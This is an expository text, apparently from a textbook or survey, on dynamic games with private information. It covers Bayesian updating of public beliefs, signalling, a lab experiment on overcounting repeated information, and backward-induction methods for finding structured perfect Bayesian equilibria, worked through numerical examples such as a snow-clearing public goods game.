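Two players take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs c. The risky option is either good or bad for the whole game, and neither player knows which. Each try pays m with a fixed probability if the option is good and never pays if it is bad. One success therefore proves that it is good, and each failure before then makes that less likely.

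Suppose that a try costs c = 1, a success pays m = 10, a good option succeeds with probability 0.2, the discount factor is δ = 0.9, and the option is good with probability 0.5 at the start. A player who tries it at belief p expects to earn 2p − 1 in that period. The try succeeds with probability 0.2p, and the player can then expect to earn 1 in every later period, which is worth 9 today. If the player would stop after a failure, the try is worthwhile when 2p − 1 + 1.8p ≥ 0. A lone player therefore stops when p falls below 1/3.8, or about 0.26, which happens after five failures.

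When results are public, the two players share one belief, and the game is a hidden stochastic game like the others in this section. Renault and colleagues report that, if the option is bad, the total number of tries is the same in every Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. It equals the five tries a lone player would make, and the equilibria differ only in who makes them and when. Five is too few, because each try informs both players but only one of them bears the loss. A planner who counted both players' payoffs would stop when the belief fell to about 0.18, after seven failures.

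When results are private, a player sees that the other has tried the risky option but not what came of it. A player who has succeeded will keep choosing the risky option forever, so another try may mean that the earlier ones went well. As a result, each player is more optimistic than if all the failures were public, and each can gain by trying again after a failure, because the other may take this as a sign of success and experiment too. The players allow for such bluffs when they interpret each other's choices, which involves beliefs about beliefs at every level.

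Renault and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has at least as many tries as when results are public, and that the players still eventually give up on a bad option. They get sharper bounds for equilibria without randomization in which a player who returns to the safe option reveals that their earlier tries failed. In these equilibria, nobody experiments at a belief below an "encouragement cut-off", the point at which a try is just worthwhile if it leads the other player to make one too (about 0.20 in the example). If the option is bad, both players' beliefs must end up below this cut-off, which takes at least seven failures in total. Each player gets there after at most seven failures of their own, so there are at most fourteen in total.

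| Situation, if the risky option is bad | Belief below which tries stop | Total number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Public results, any Nash equilibrium | 0.26 | 5 |
| Planner who counts both players' payoffs | 0.18 | 7 |
| Private results, equilibria of the restricted kind | 0.20 | 7 to 14 |

In general, these equilibria have at most two fewer tries than the planner would choose, and at most twice as many. Hiding the results can therefore correct the shortage of experiments, but it can also produce too many. The bounds do not cover every case, because for some parameters no equilibrium of this kind exists and the players have to randomize.

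## Working out beliefs about other players' private states

In the pricing game, both firms could compute the probability of a boom without knowing each other's strategies, because neither firm's price could depend on a state that neither firm saw. In the public goods game, a player's choice depends on that player's cost, so anyone inferring the cost from the choice has to know the player's strategy.

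### Updating the belief about one player

Let π(x) be the public belief that player i's current state is x. A prescription is a rule for one period that tells a player which action, or which probabilities over actions, to use for each possible private state. Write γ(aᵢ | x) for the probability that player i's prescription gives to action aᵢ in state x. After everyone has seen the period's actions a, the public belief that player i's next state is x′ becomes:

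π′(x′) = Σ_x π(x) γ(aᵢ | x) Q(x′ | x, a) ÷ Σ_x π(x) γ(aᵢ | x)

- π(x) is the prior, which sums up what the record showed before this period.
- γ(aᵢ | x) measures how well state x explains the action. If it is the same for every state, the action carries no information about the current state.
- Q(x′ | x, a) is the transition probability, the chance that the state moves from x to x′. It can depend on everyone's actions, since a neighbour who shovels today may have a sore back tomorrow.
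- The denominator is the overall probability of the action, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If it is zero, players need some other rule.

In the first period of the public goods game, suppose again that high-cost players never contribute and low-cost players contribute with probability 20/27. Player 2 does not contribute.

| Player 2's cost | Prior | Probability of not contributing | Prior × probability | New belief |
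|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | 0.9 | 7/27 | 0.233 | 0.7 |

Dividing each product by their total, 1/3, gives the new beliefs, including the 0.3 chance of a high cost from the earlier comparison with hidden choices. This chance is only 0.3 because low-cost players are nine times as common to begin with, and more than a quarter of them also stay indoors.

Costs in this game never change, so the transition probability does not affect beliefs. If each cost switched overnight with probability 0.1, the chance of a high cost on the second morning would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 after no contribution. After a contribution, which shows that the player's cost was low that day, it would be 0.1.

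The model of Ouyang and colleagues includes noisy public observations, which add one more factor to the rule. Suppose that 60% of high-cost players and 20% of low-cost players have a visible limp. If player 2 stays indoors and everyone later sees player 2 limping, the two products become 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.233 × 0.2 = 0.047. The chance that player 2 has a high cost is then about 0.56.

### Why the beliefs can be kept separate

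Player 1 knows player 1's own states as well as the public record. Under the assumptions of Vasal and colleagues, those states give no further evidence about player 2. The players' first states are drawn independently, each later state depends only on that player's own previous state and the public actions, and the players randomize independently of one another.

Take two players and fix a public record h. For any sequence of states x₁ that player 1 might have had, multiply the probabilities of everything that had to happen on player 1's side: the first state, the recorded action in that state, the next state, the next recorded action, and so on. Call the result F₁(x₁), and define F₂(x₂) in the same way. Player 1 never sees player 2's states, and chance does not use them when it changes player 1's state, so F₁ depends only on x₁ and the record. The probability of both sequences together with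 the record is therefore:

P(x₁, x₂, h) = F₁(x₁) × F₂(x₂)

To get the belief, divide by the total probability of the record, which is the sum of this product over all possible x₁ and x₂. Since each factor involves only one player's states, the sum of the products equals the product of the sums:

P(x₁, x₂ | h) = [F₁(x₁) ÷ ΣF₁] × [F₂(x₂) ÷ ΣF₂]

The joint belief is thus a product of separate beliefs, one for each player. If neither neighbour contributes in the first period, the public belief about the two costs is:

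| | Player 2's cost is high | Player 2's cost is low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's cost is high | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Player 1's cost is low | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Player 1 knows which row applies. In the first row, the chance that player 2's cost is high is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3, and in the second it is 0.21 ÷ 0.70 = 0.3. In general, once player 1 conditions on x₁, the factor F₁(x₁) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves F₂(x₂) ÷ ΣF₂, which anyone who knows player 2's strategy can compute from the record.

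The same reasoning applies to a third neighbour. Players 1 and 2 hold the same belief about player 3, F₃(x₃) ÷ ΣF₃, whatever their own costs are.

The proof uses public actions in its first step, where each player's action is known from the record. If players learn only that the path is clear, the analyst has to add the probabilities of three different pairs of actions. Each probability is a product, but a sum of products is not usually a product. This is why the two costs stopped being independent after the hidden round.

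Ouyang and colleagues prove the result by induction, showing that if the beliefs are separate at the start of a period, the update keeps them separate. Their proof covers strategies that depend on a player's current state and a public summary of the record. Public observations like the limp preserve this separation because each depends on only one player's state.

Their conditional-independence lemma extends the result to deviations. Suppose player 1 secretly abandons the expected strategy. Player 1's strategy appears only in F₁, which cancels, so player 1's belief about the others is still correct. The others still interpret player 1's actions using the expected strategy, so they may be wrong about player 1, but player 1 knows what they believe. For instance, a low-cost player who had decided never to contribute would know that the other player had raised the probability they assign to a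 high cost to 0.3.

Separate beliefs also require far fewer numbers. For ten neighbours with two possible costs each, they require ten, while a general joint belief requires 1,023, because there are 1,024 combinations of costs and the probabilities must add up to 1.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Player 2's belief about player 1's cost is the public belief, which player 1 can compute. After a first period without contributions, player 1 knows that player 2 puts the chance at 0.3, player 2 knows that player 1 knows this, and so on. Every level of this hierarchy contains the same number, so the players don't have to track the levels separately. Player 1's only private information about the states is player 1's own state.

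This removes uncertainty about what others believe about the states, provided everyone knows the prior and the strategies and uses the same update rule. Player 1 still does not know what player 2 will do next, because that depends on player 2's cost and on any randomizing.

### The same action, different reasons

The public record shows what each player did but not why. Suppose high-cost players never contribute, and one player does not contribute in the first period. The others' conclusion about that player's cost should depend on what they expected low-cost players to do.

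| Probability that a low-cost player contributes | Chance of a high cost after no contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.18 |
| 20/27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

More than one of these rows can occur in equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the public goods game, each player contributes in the first period with probability 20/27 if their cost is low. In another, player 1 never contributes in the first period, and player 2 contributes whenever their cost is low. Observers who see the same actions will therefore form different beliefs if they assume different equilibria. If nobody contributes, the probability that a player's cost is high is 0.3 for both players in the first equilibrium, but 0.1 for player 1 and 1 for player 2 in the second.

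Leaving the factor γ out of the update rule would make the belief strategy-independent. But in this game the belief would then stay at 0.1 whatever the players did, because all of the public evidence about costs comes through γ.

Whether this evidence is useful to players depends on the game. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish four cases by whose payoffs the private state affects. They count only direct effects, where a player's expected future payoff changes with the state while everything else stays fixed.

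| Whose payoffs the private state affects | Example | Does signalling occur? |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own, now and later, but not the others' later payoffs | A neighbour's cost of clearing snow | Yes |
| Not the player's own now, but the others' later | What an adviser knows when sending a costless message | Sometimes |
| The player's own now and the others' later | A worker's ability when choosing how long to study | Sometimes |
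| Nobody's after the current period | A set-up cost that chance redraws every period | No |

Player 2's cost does not directly affect player 1's payoff, but player 1 cares about it because it helps predict whether player 2 will contribute in the next period. These conditions make signalling useful but do not guarantee it, so Ouyang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that signalling occurs in games of this kind. In the equilibrium where player 1 never contributes in the first period, player 1 makes the same choice at either cost, so player 2 learns nothing about that cost from the choice.

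Economists call the adviser's message cheap talk because the choice of message doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff. The message is therefore informative only if the adviser gains when the listener knows the truth. The same game can have one equilibrium in which the messages are informative and another in which everyone ignores them.

In Michael Spence's classic example of signalling, a worker's choice of education shows an employer how able the worker is. But if workers of every ability choose the same amount of education, the employer learns nothing from it. Vasal and colleagues list other examples of signalling, such as a warranty that shows a product is good, or a large insurance deductible that shows the buyer is healthy. Members of a team, by contrast, all want the same outcome, and informing one another through their actions can help them reach it.

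Players can still coordinate on events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs. In a repeated game, for example, they may agree to punish each other after a certain public signal, which can create additional equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues don't count this as signalling because the event does not transmit anyone's private information.

### When private observations are linked

The proof that beliefs separate fails if the players' private information concerns the same thing. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos give the example of a network that is either secure or not. An honest user wants to request services if it is secure, and an attacker wants to attack if it is not. Each sees the other's actions and privately tests the network. A test is wrong with probability 0.1 if the player has just used the network, and 0.4 if the player has been idle.

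Suppose the user and the attacker both start with a belief of 0.5 that the network is secure, and each gets one private reading with an error rate of 0.1. If the user's reading is "secure", the user's belief rises to 0.9, and the probability that the attacker got the same reading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the user's reading is "not secure", the probability that the attacker's was "secure" is 0.18.

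The attacker does not know whether the user's figure is 0.82 or 0.18, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs returns. Public actions do not stop it, because it starts before anyone has acted.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos stop it by using the fact that the readings are independent given the state of the network. Everyone can work out what the attacker would probably believe if the network were secure, and if it were not. Their paper calls this the conditional public belief.

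| If the network is | Probability that the attacker's belief in "secure" is 0.9 | Probability that it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Not secure | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both players know this table. The user does not know which row applies, but has a belief about it, and weights the rows accordingly. With a belief of 0.9 in "secure", the probability that the attacker also has a belief of 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is the 0.82 from before. In general, if ξᵢ(v) is player i's belief that the hidden fact is v, and π(ξⱼ | v) is the conditional public belief about player j's belief, then:

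P(player j's belief is ξⱼ | what player i knows) = Σ_v π(ξⱼ | v) ξᵢ(v)

Player i's belief about player j's belief is thus a known function of player i's own belief about the hidden fact. Player i can therefore use a probability distribution over the hidden fact to compute one over player j's belief, and so on for every higher level. The hierarchy of beliefs still exists, but players don't need to store its higher levels separately.

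Players can then draw different conclusions from the same action. Suppose the attacker attacks only after a reading of "not secure", and the user sees an attack. The attack has probability 0.1 if the network is secure and 0.9 if it is not. A user whose belief in "secure" was 0.9 lowers it to (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5, because the attack offsets the user's own reading. A user whose belief was 0.1 lowers it to about 0.01. If the players' states were independent, everyone would have drawn the same conclusion from the attack.

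This solution makes the public belief more complicated. In the public goods game, the public belief about each player is one number. Here it is a distribution over what that player might believe, for each possible value of the hidden fact, and the set of beliefs a player might hold can grow with every new reading. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos get a more compact description when the hidden fact and the errors follow normal distributions and strategies are linear. Each private belief is then also normal, with a variance that everyone can compute, and each player's estimate of another's estimate is a linear function of their own. But part of the public summary still depends on the actions players take, so nobody can calculate that part before the game starts.

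### How well people read a public record

These results assume that everyone interprets the record correctly and knows that everyone else does. Players can err by treating each action as independent evidence when the player who took it had already seen the earlier ones. The update rule avoids this error because it uses the probability of an action given the record at that time. For example, if financial analysts all read yesterday's enthusiastic reports before writing their own, a merely good report today should lower estimates of the asset's value.

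Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people make this correction. They gave 168 students at University College London a deliberately simple task. A computer simulated 100 coin flips for each participant in turn, and the participant privately learned the number of heads minus the number of tails. After seeing everyone's earlier estimates, the participant estimated the sum of that signal and all signals from earlier periods. A perfect estimate earned £24, and each point of error reduced the payment by £0.25. Participants did not learn the true totals during the experiment.

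Half of the participants moved one at a time, one per period for 24 periods. If everyone before you has calculated correctly, the latest estimate already contains all the earlier signals, so you only need to add your own. Participants did this in 385 of 504 cases, or 76%. They earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

The other half moved four at a time for six periods. In the second period, a participant should add up the four estimates from the first. In the third, adding up all the earlier estimates would be a serious mistake. Each of the four second-period estimates includes all four first-period signals, so their sum counts each of those signals four times. The participant should instead take the sum of the second-period estimates, subtract three times the sum of the first-period estimates, and add their own signal.

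Only about 35% of third-period estimates followed this rule, and about 10% of later ones followed the more complicated rules for those periods. From the third period on, 77 estimates exactly matched the result of simply adding up everything, and 53 exactly matched the theory. Most matched neither, but 78% of all errors were in the direction of overcounting. In a regression, a first-period signal, which should always have a weight of 1, had a weight of about 3 in third-period estimates and almost 20 in sixth-period ones.

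Eyster and colleagues describe one game in full. In the first period, the participants received signals of −8, −10, −6 and 6 and reported them correctly. By the third period, the earlier signals added up to −10, but two participants added up all the earlier estimates instead and answered −98 and −96. By the sixth period, the earlier signals added up to −12, and the four estimates were −34, −1,654, −1,732 and −2,046.

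The participant who answered −2,046 had followed the theoretically correct rule exactly. That rule is right only if everyone else has followed it too. A player who doubts this must guess how each of the others interpreted the record, and so must again form beliefs about other people's beliefs, even though every action is public.

| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
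| Average earnings from reporting only one's own signals | £16.99 | £18.32 |
| Best reduction in the weight given to others' estimates | 31% | 98% |

So participants who moved four at a time would have done better if they had never seen the record. The results for those who moved one at a time are more encouraging, but they also depend on the length of the game. Errors persisted because later participants built on them. After the third period, 75% of participants used the standard rule but only 17% got the right total. When Eyster and colleagues simulated a 48-period game with the same mix of behaviour, the last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by relying on private signals alone.

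The experiment replaced Bayes' rule with addition and subtraction, so it cleanly tests whether people notice repeated information. It is less clear how far its numerical results apply to ordinary judgments about other people's behaviour. *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) cites related evidence, including a field experiment in which people who dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours failed to account for repeated information.

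The evidence is mixed. *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants took turns stating their beliefs about the value of a good, each after seeing a private signal and the earlier statements. A model of overconfidence fitted the results better than one in which people overlook repetition. However, the participants moved in sequence, an arrangement in which Eyster and colleagues found only mild overcounting. Overcounting seems to be most harmful when several people act at once on the same record, as the players do in every period of the public goods game.

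## Solving the game backward from its last period

Bayes' rule turns strategies into beliefs, but an analyst still has to find the strategies. The natural method is to work backward from the last period, but with private states, solving that period requires knowing the beliefs. Vasal and colleagues therefore solve the last period for every public belief the players could hold when it begins.

### The two passes

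The method applies to games with public actions and independent private states. It searches for structured equilibria, which are perfect Bayesian equilibria in which each player's action depends only on the public belief and the player's own current private state. The analyst needs one prescription per player for each period and each belief. In the public goods game, a prescription consists of two probabilities, one of contributing when the player's cost is low and one of contributing when it is high.

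The backward pass works as follows:

1. Set the value of everything after the last period to zero.
2. In the last period, take a public belief π and find prescriptions that are best responses to one another at that belief. Do this for every possible π.
3. Record the continuation value V(π, x). This is what a player with private state x expects to earn from this period on if the public belief is π and everyone follows the prescriptions.
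4. Go back one period and repeat steps 2 and 3, adding to each player's payoff the continuation value at the belief that the period's actions will produce. Continue until the first period.

The result is a lookup table of prescriptions for every period and every belief. In the forward pass, the analyst starts from the prior, looks up the first-period prescriptions, and uses Bayes' rule to find the belief after each possible combination of actions. The analyst then looks up the second-period prescriptions for those beliefs and continues in the same way through the last period. The set of possible beliefs is the same in every period, so the work grows linearly with the number of periods, while the number of public records grows exponentially.

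Vasal and colleagues prove that the strategies and beliefs found this way form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even if a deviating player can use the entire history. If everyone else follows a structured strategy, the public belief and a player's own state are enough to predict everything that affects that player's future payoffs, so remembering more of the history does not help. They also prove that the method can find every structured equilibrium.

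### The second morning

In the public goods game, let π₁ and π₂ be the public probabilities that player 1 and player 2 have a high cost. High-cost players never contribute on the second morning, because they would lose 0.2 and there is no third morning to influence.

A low-cost player earns 0.8 by contributing. Staying indoors earns the player 1 if the other contributes and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the probability that the other contributes. Since only low-cost players contribute, that probability is at most 1 minus the chance that the other's cost is high. If that chance is above 0.2, a threshold equal to the low cost, staying indoors is worth less than 0.8 and a low-cost player contributes.

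| Public belief | Low-cost player 1 | Low-cost player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ and π₂ both above 0.2 | Contributes | Contributes |
| π₁ below 0.2, π₂ above 0.2 | Contributes | Does not contribute |
| π₁ above 0.2, π₂ below 0.2 | Does not contribute | Contributes |
| π₁ and π₂ both below 0.2 | Contributes with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 − π₁) | Contributes with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 − π₂) |

When both beliefs are below 0.2, there are two more solutions, in which one low-cost player always contributes and the other never does. Vasal and colleagues use the randomized solution in their example. In that solution, each player contributes with an overall probability of 0.8, which leaves a low-cost opponent indifferent between contributing and not contributing.

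The two middle rows show why a reputation for high costs is valuable. Suppose player 2 is known to have a low cost and the public belief about player 1 is 0.3. Player 2 then clears the path, and player 1 earns 1 even if player 1's cost is low. If the belief about player 1 were 0.1, a low-cost player 1 would earn only 0.8.

### The first morning

Suppose everyone expects low-cost players to contribute with probability p on the first morning, and high-cost players not to contribute. A low-cost player can then work out the total value of each choice over both mornings.

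| Expected p | Belief about a player who does not contribute | Total from contributing | Total from not contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.18 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 20/27 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

A low-cost player would rather contribute if everyone expects low-cost players to stay indoors. But if everyone expects them to contribute, staying indoors looks like proof of a high cost, so a low-cost player would rather stay indoors. A low-cost player is willing to randomize as everyone expects only when the probability is 20/27.

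The totals at 20/27 come from the second-morning table. Each player contributes on the first morning with an overall probability of 2/3.

- A low-cost player who contributes earns 0.8 today and reveals the low cost. If the other player also contributed, both will randomize tomorrow, which is worth 0.8. If not, the player will have to clear the path again, which is also worth 0.8. The total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.
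- A low-cost player who does not contribute earns 2/3 today on average, and the belief about that player rises to 0.3. If the other player contributed, the other will do the work tomorrow too, which is worth 1. If not, every low-cost player will contribute tomorrow, which is worth 0.8. Tomorrow is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.933, and the total is 0.667 + 0.933 = 1.6.

A low-cost player who stays indoors loses 0.133 today and gains 0.133 tomorrow by changing the other player's belief. Concern for reputation makes low-cost players contribute less often than they would with only one morning, when the probability is 8/9 in the randomized solution. High-cost players do better by staying indoors on the first morning, which gives them a total of 1.57, compared with 0.33 if they contribute.

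The paper's printed formula gives a belief of about 0.13 after a player does not contribute, but Bayes' rule gives 0.3. The equilibrium depends on this difference. At 0.13, which is below the threshold, staying indoors would be worth only 0.667 + 0.8 = 1.467, so low-cost players would no longer be willing to randomize.

### Why each period is a fixed-point problem

If a low-cost player 1 secretly decides not to contribute on the first morning, player 2 still raises the probability of a high cost to 0.3, because player 2 sees the action but not the plan.

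When evaluating a deviation, the analyst must keep the belief update fixed at the equilibrium prescription, including for the deviating player. If the analyst instead recomputed the belief from player 1's new plan of never contributing, staying indoors would reveal nothing, so the belief would remain at 0.1 and the deviation would appear to be worth 1.467 instead of 1.6.

Let γ* be the equilibrium prescriptions, R player i's payoff in the current period, and F the update rule that gives the next public belief. For each private state xᵢ, the condition is:

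γ*ᵢ(· | xᵢ) maximizes, over g, the expected value of R(x, a) + V(F(π, γ*, a), xᵢ′)

Here player i draws an action from g, and the others follow γ*. Unlike in ordinary maximization, where the analyst knows the objective from the start, the objective in this condition depends on the solution γ*, because γ* determines how others interpret the actions. The analyst therefore has to guess γ*, compute the beliefs it would produce, and check that no player wants to depart from it, as in the table of values for p.

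This is still a much smaller problem than finding an equilibrium of the whole game at once, because the guess covers one period at one belief, and later periods affect it only through V.

### Two equilibria from the forward pass

In the symmetric equilibrium, each player initially has a high cost with probability 0.1, and low-cost players contribute with probability 20/27 on the first morning. If neither player contributes, the probability that each has a high cost rises to 0.3, and low-cost players contribute on the second morning. If only one player contributes, that player contributes again, and the other does not contribute, whatever their cost. If both contribute, each is certain that the other's cost is low, and each contributes again with probability 0.8.

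The same second-morning table also supports the asymmetric equilibrium. In this equilibrium, player 1 never contributes on the first morning and player 2 contributes then only if player 2's cost is low, so only player 2's choice reveals a cost.

If player 2 contributes on the first morning, the believed probability of a high cost is 0.1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. On the second morning, a low-cost player 1 then contributes with probability 8/9, and player 2 contributes with probability 0.8. If player 2 does not contribute on the first morning, everyone knows that player 2's cost is high, and a low-cost player 1 contributes on the second morning. Player 1 never contributes on the first morning in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine the belief about player 1 after such a contribution. Vasal and colleagues leave the belief at 0.1, which is one of several possible rules.

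Nobody gains by deviating. A low-cost player 1 gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 over the two mornings by staying indoors and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 by contributing. A low-cost player 2 gets 1.6 by contributing. Staying indoors would give player 2 a reputation for high costs, but a total payoff of only 0 + 0.9 = 0.9.

| Expected total payoff | Symmetric equilibrium | Asymmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, low cost | 1.60 | 1.70 |
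| Player 1, high cost | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Player 2, low cost | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Player 2, high cost | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| Both players together, before they learn their costs | 3.19 | 3.22 |

Another equilibrium reverses the roles, and choosing a different solution for the second morning produces still others. Suppose that when both beliefs are below 0.2, a low-cost player 1 always contributes and player 2 never does. Then, in one first-morning solution, low-cost player 1 contributes with probability 8/9 and low-cost player 2 with probability 20/27. The method gives no reason to prefer one of these equilibria to another.

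### Prescriptions in team problems

The idea of choosing prescriptions instead of actions comes from the study of teams, whose members share a goal but have different information. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed it into the common-information approach. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the members share. Each period, the coordinator gives every member a prescription, which the member applies to their private information to choose an action. The coordinator faces a single-player problem with a hidden state, so the theory of POMDPs applies.

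Mahajan's control-sharing model is the team counterpart of a game with public actions. Each controller sees the state of its own part of a system, and all controllers see one another's past actions.

If the two neighbours were a team maximizing their total payoff, their coordinator would also consider what their actions reveal. The best plan for a single morning is to send out player 1 regardless of player 1's cost, which earns 1.70 on average, or 3.40 over two mornings. But the coordinator can do slightly better by asking player 1 to contribute on the first morning only if the cost is low. This earns 1.62 that morning and reveals player 1's cost. On the second morning, the coordinator sends out player 1 if that cost is low and player 2 otherwise, which earns 1.79 and brings the total to 3.41.

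In a team, the coordinator can find this plan by ordinary maximization, because everyone knows when a prescription changes and interprets the actions accordingly. In a game, a player can secretly abandon a prescription, and the others will keep interpreting that player's actions as if the player were still following it. Vasal and colleagues therefore took the form of the strategies from team theory but needed a new equilibrium condition.

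*Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches to study competing teams whose members learn each other's states after a delay. It replaces each team with a coordinator and solves the game between the coordinators.

### When beliefs do not depend on strategies

Nayyar and colleagues brought the common-information approach to games by assuming that the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies. A deviation then cannot cause anyone to misinterpret an action, and there is no signalling. At each belief, the players face a one-period game with private information, with continuation values added to the payoffs. There is always an equilibrium in which players use only the public belief and their private information.

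The public goods game doesn't meet this assumption. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to games like it. Their common information based perfect Bayesian equilibrium is close to a structured equilibrium, but their model also includes public evidence besides the actions. According to Vasal and colleagues, the related work on sellers in a market requires solving for the strategies and the belief update rules together. Their own method first fixes the form of the update rule, including what it does after an action of probability zero, and then solves for the prescriptions.

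Games with private states are easy to solve by either approach if the states change on their own and no player's current payoff depends on that player's own state. These games always have a solution in which players ignore their states and consider only the current period. Their actions then reveal nothing and don't affect the future.

### Games without a structured equilibrium

Every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have a structured one. The usual existence proofs require payoffs to change continuously with strategies. Payoffs can jump in the backward pass because a small change in a prescription can move a belief across a threshold and change how everyone plays afterwards.

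The public goods game has such a jump. If the low cost were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the second-morning threshold would also be 0.3. The belief about a player who stays indoors would reach this threshold at p = 20/27, the same value as before only by coincidence. Just below that value of p, a low-cost player would get 1.40 by contributing and 1.37 by staying indoors. Just above it, contributing would still give 1.40, but staying indoors would give 1.57. The two values are never equal, so there is no symmetric solution of the earlier kind. The asymmetric equilibrium still works, so the game still has a structured equilibrium.

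Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a solution to exist when there are two players, each with two fixed private states and two actions. Wherever a player's gain from choosing one action over the other jumps, the gain must either be zero at that point or keep the same sign nearby. The condition is not necessary, because the first morning of their example violates it and still has solutions.

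Tang and colleagues describe a game in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* that has no structured equilibrium. As in the earlier example with hidden actions, Alice sees 1 or −1 with equal probability and either keeps the number or flips its sign. This time Bob sees whether she flipped it but gets no reading of the number, and then chooses up or down. Alice gets 2 if the final number is 1 and Bob chooses up, 1 if it is −1 and Bob chooses down, and 0 otherwise. On top of this, she gets a bonus c, less than 1/3, for keeping the number. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

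In the only equilibrium, Alice makes the new number 1 with probability 1/3, whatever the original number was. So whether Bob sees her flip the number or keep it, he believes the new number is 1 with probability 1/3. Either choice gives him an expected loss of 2/3, so he is indifferent. But Alice will randomize only if Bob chooses up with probability 1/3 + c after a flip and 1/3 − c otherwise.

If c = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.433 and 0.233. When the original number is −1, Alice gets 2 × 0.433 = 0.867 by flipping it and 0.1 + 0.767 = 0.867 by keeping it. When the original number is 1, either choice gives her 0.567. If Bob chose up with the same probability after both actions, he could not make her indifferent in both cases, because that probability would have to be 0.367 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

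A structured strategy requires Bob to behave the same way whenever his belief is the same. In this game, he has to behave differently after two records that lead to the same belief, even though the difference between them doesn't affect his own payoff.

This example disproves a conjecture by Ouyang and colleagues that equilibria of their kind always exist. It also contradicts *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020), which presents a proof that structured equilibria always exist in finite-horizon games. The proof uses a sequence of slightly altered games and relies on the false assumption that the limit of structured strategies is itself structured. Along such a sequence, Bob's beliefs after the two actions might be 0.33 and 0.34, so he could respond differently to each. In the limit, the beliefs become equal but his responses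 can still differ, which a structured strategy does not allow.

Tang, Tavafoghi and their co-authors report that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had already found a game with observed actions and fixed private types in which a similar equilibrium did not exist. Maskin and Tirole instead took the limit of approximate equilibria, in which players may forgo small gains.

### What players can safely forget

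A structured strategy discards the player's own past private states and any details of the public record that do not affect the current belief. Tang and colleagues show that discarding the private states has different consequences from discarding the public details.

The information a player remembers is called unilaterally sufficient if it meets two conditions. It must predict the current state and everything the other players know as well as the player's full history does. Given this information, the forgotten part of the history must also contain no evidence about the other players' strategies. If every player's remembered information meets both conditions, players who use only that information can achieve every payoff combination possible in a Nash equilibrium or a sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

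In games with independent private states and public actions, the full public record and the player's current state pass the test, so players can forget their old private states. If a strategy uses an old state, it affects everyone else as if the player had randomized, so the player can replace the old state with a random draw.

Reducing the public record to a belief can eliminate equilibria, even in a game with nothing hidden. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, Alice first chooses whether to take 1 from Bob. Bob sees her choice and then either rewards her with 1 or penalizes her by 1, neither of which affects his payoff. In one equilibrium, he rewards her if she took nothing and penalizes her otherwise. Alice then prefers to take nothing and get 1, because taking 1 from Bob would leave her with 1 − 1 = 0.

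With no private states, the public belief never changes, so under a structured strategy Bob's response cannot depend on what Alice did. Alice therefore always takes the money. A structured equilibrium exists in this game, but Bob gets −1 in it instead of 0. In general, structured equilibria exclude threats and rewards that depend on past behaviour, except where that behaviour changes beliefs about private states.

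Tang and colleagues also define a weaker test, mutually sufficient information, which requires only that each player's remembered information be enough when the other players also use only theirs. Passing it guarantees at least one equilibrium, but some equilibrium payoffs may be lost. The strategy-independent beliefs of Nayyar and colleagues pass this test when combined with each player's private information. Both tests apply only to summaries that can be computed without knowing the strategies, so they exclude the public belief in a signalling game. It is an open problem whether some other summary that depends on strategies could guarantee an equilibrium or preserve all of them.

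### Computing the table

The backward pass requires a solution for every public belief, and there are infinitely many. On the second morning of the public goods game, the solution has a simple formula in each region of beliefs, but most games have no such formulas. An analyst usually has to solve the game at each belief on a grid and interpolate between them. With two possible costs and steps of 0.01, the grid has 101² = 10,201 points for two players and about 10²⁰ for ten, so the method handles long games much more easily than games with many players.

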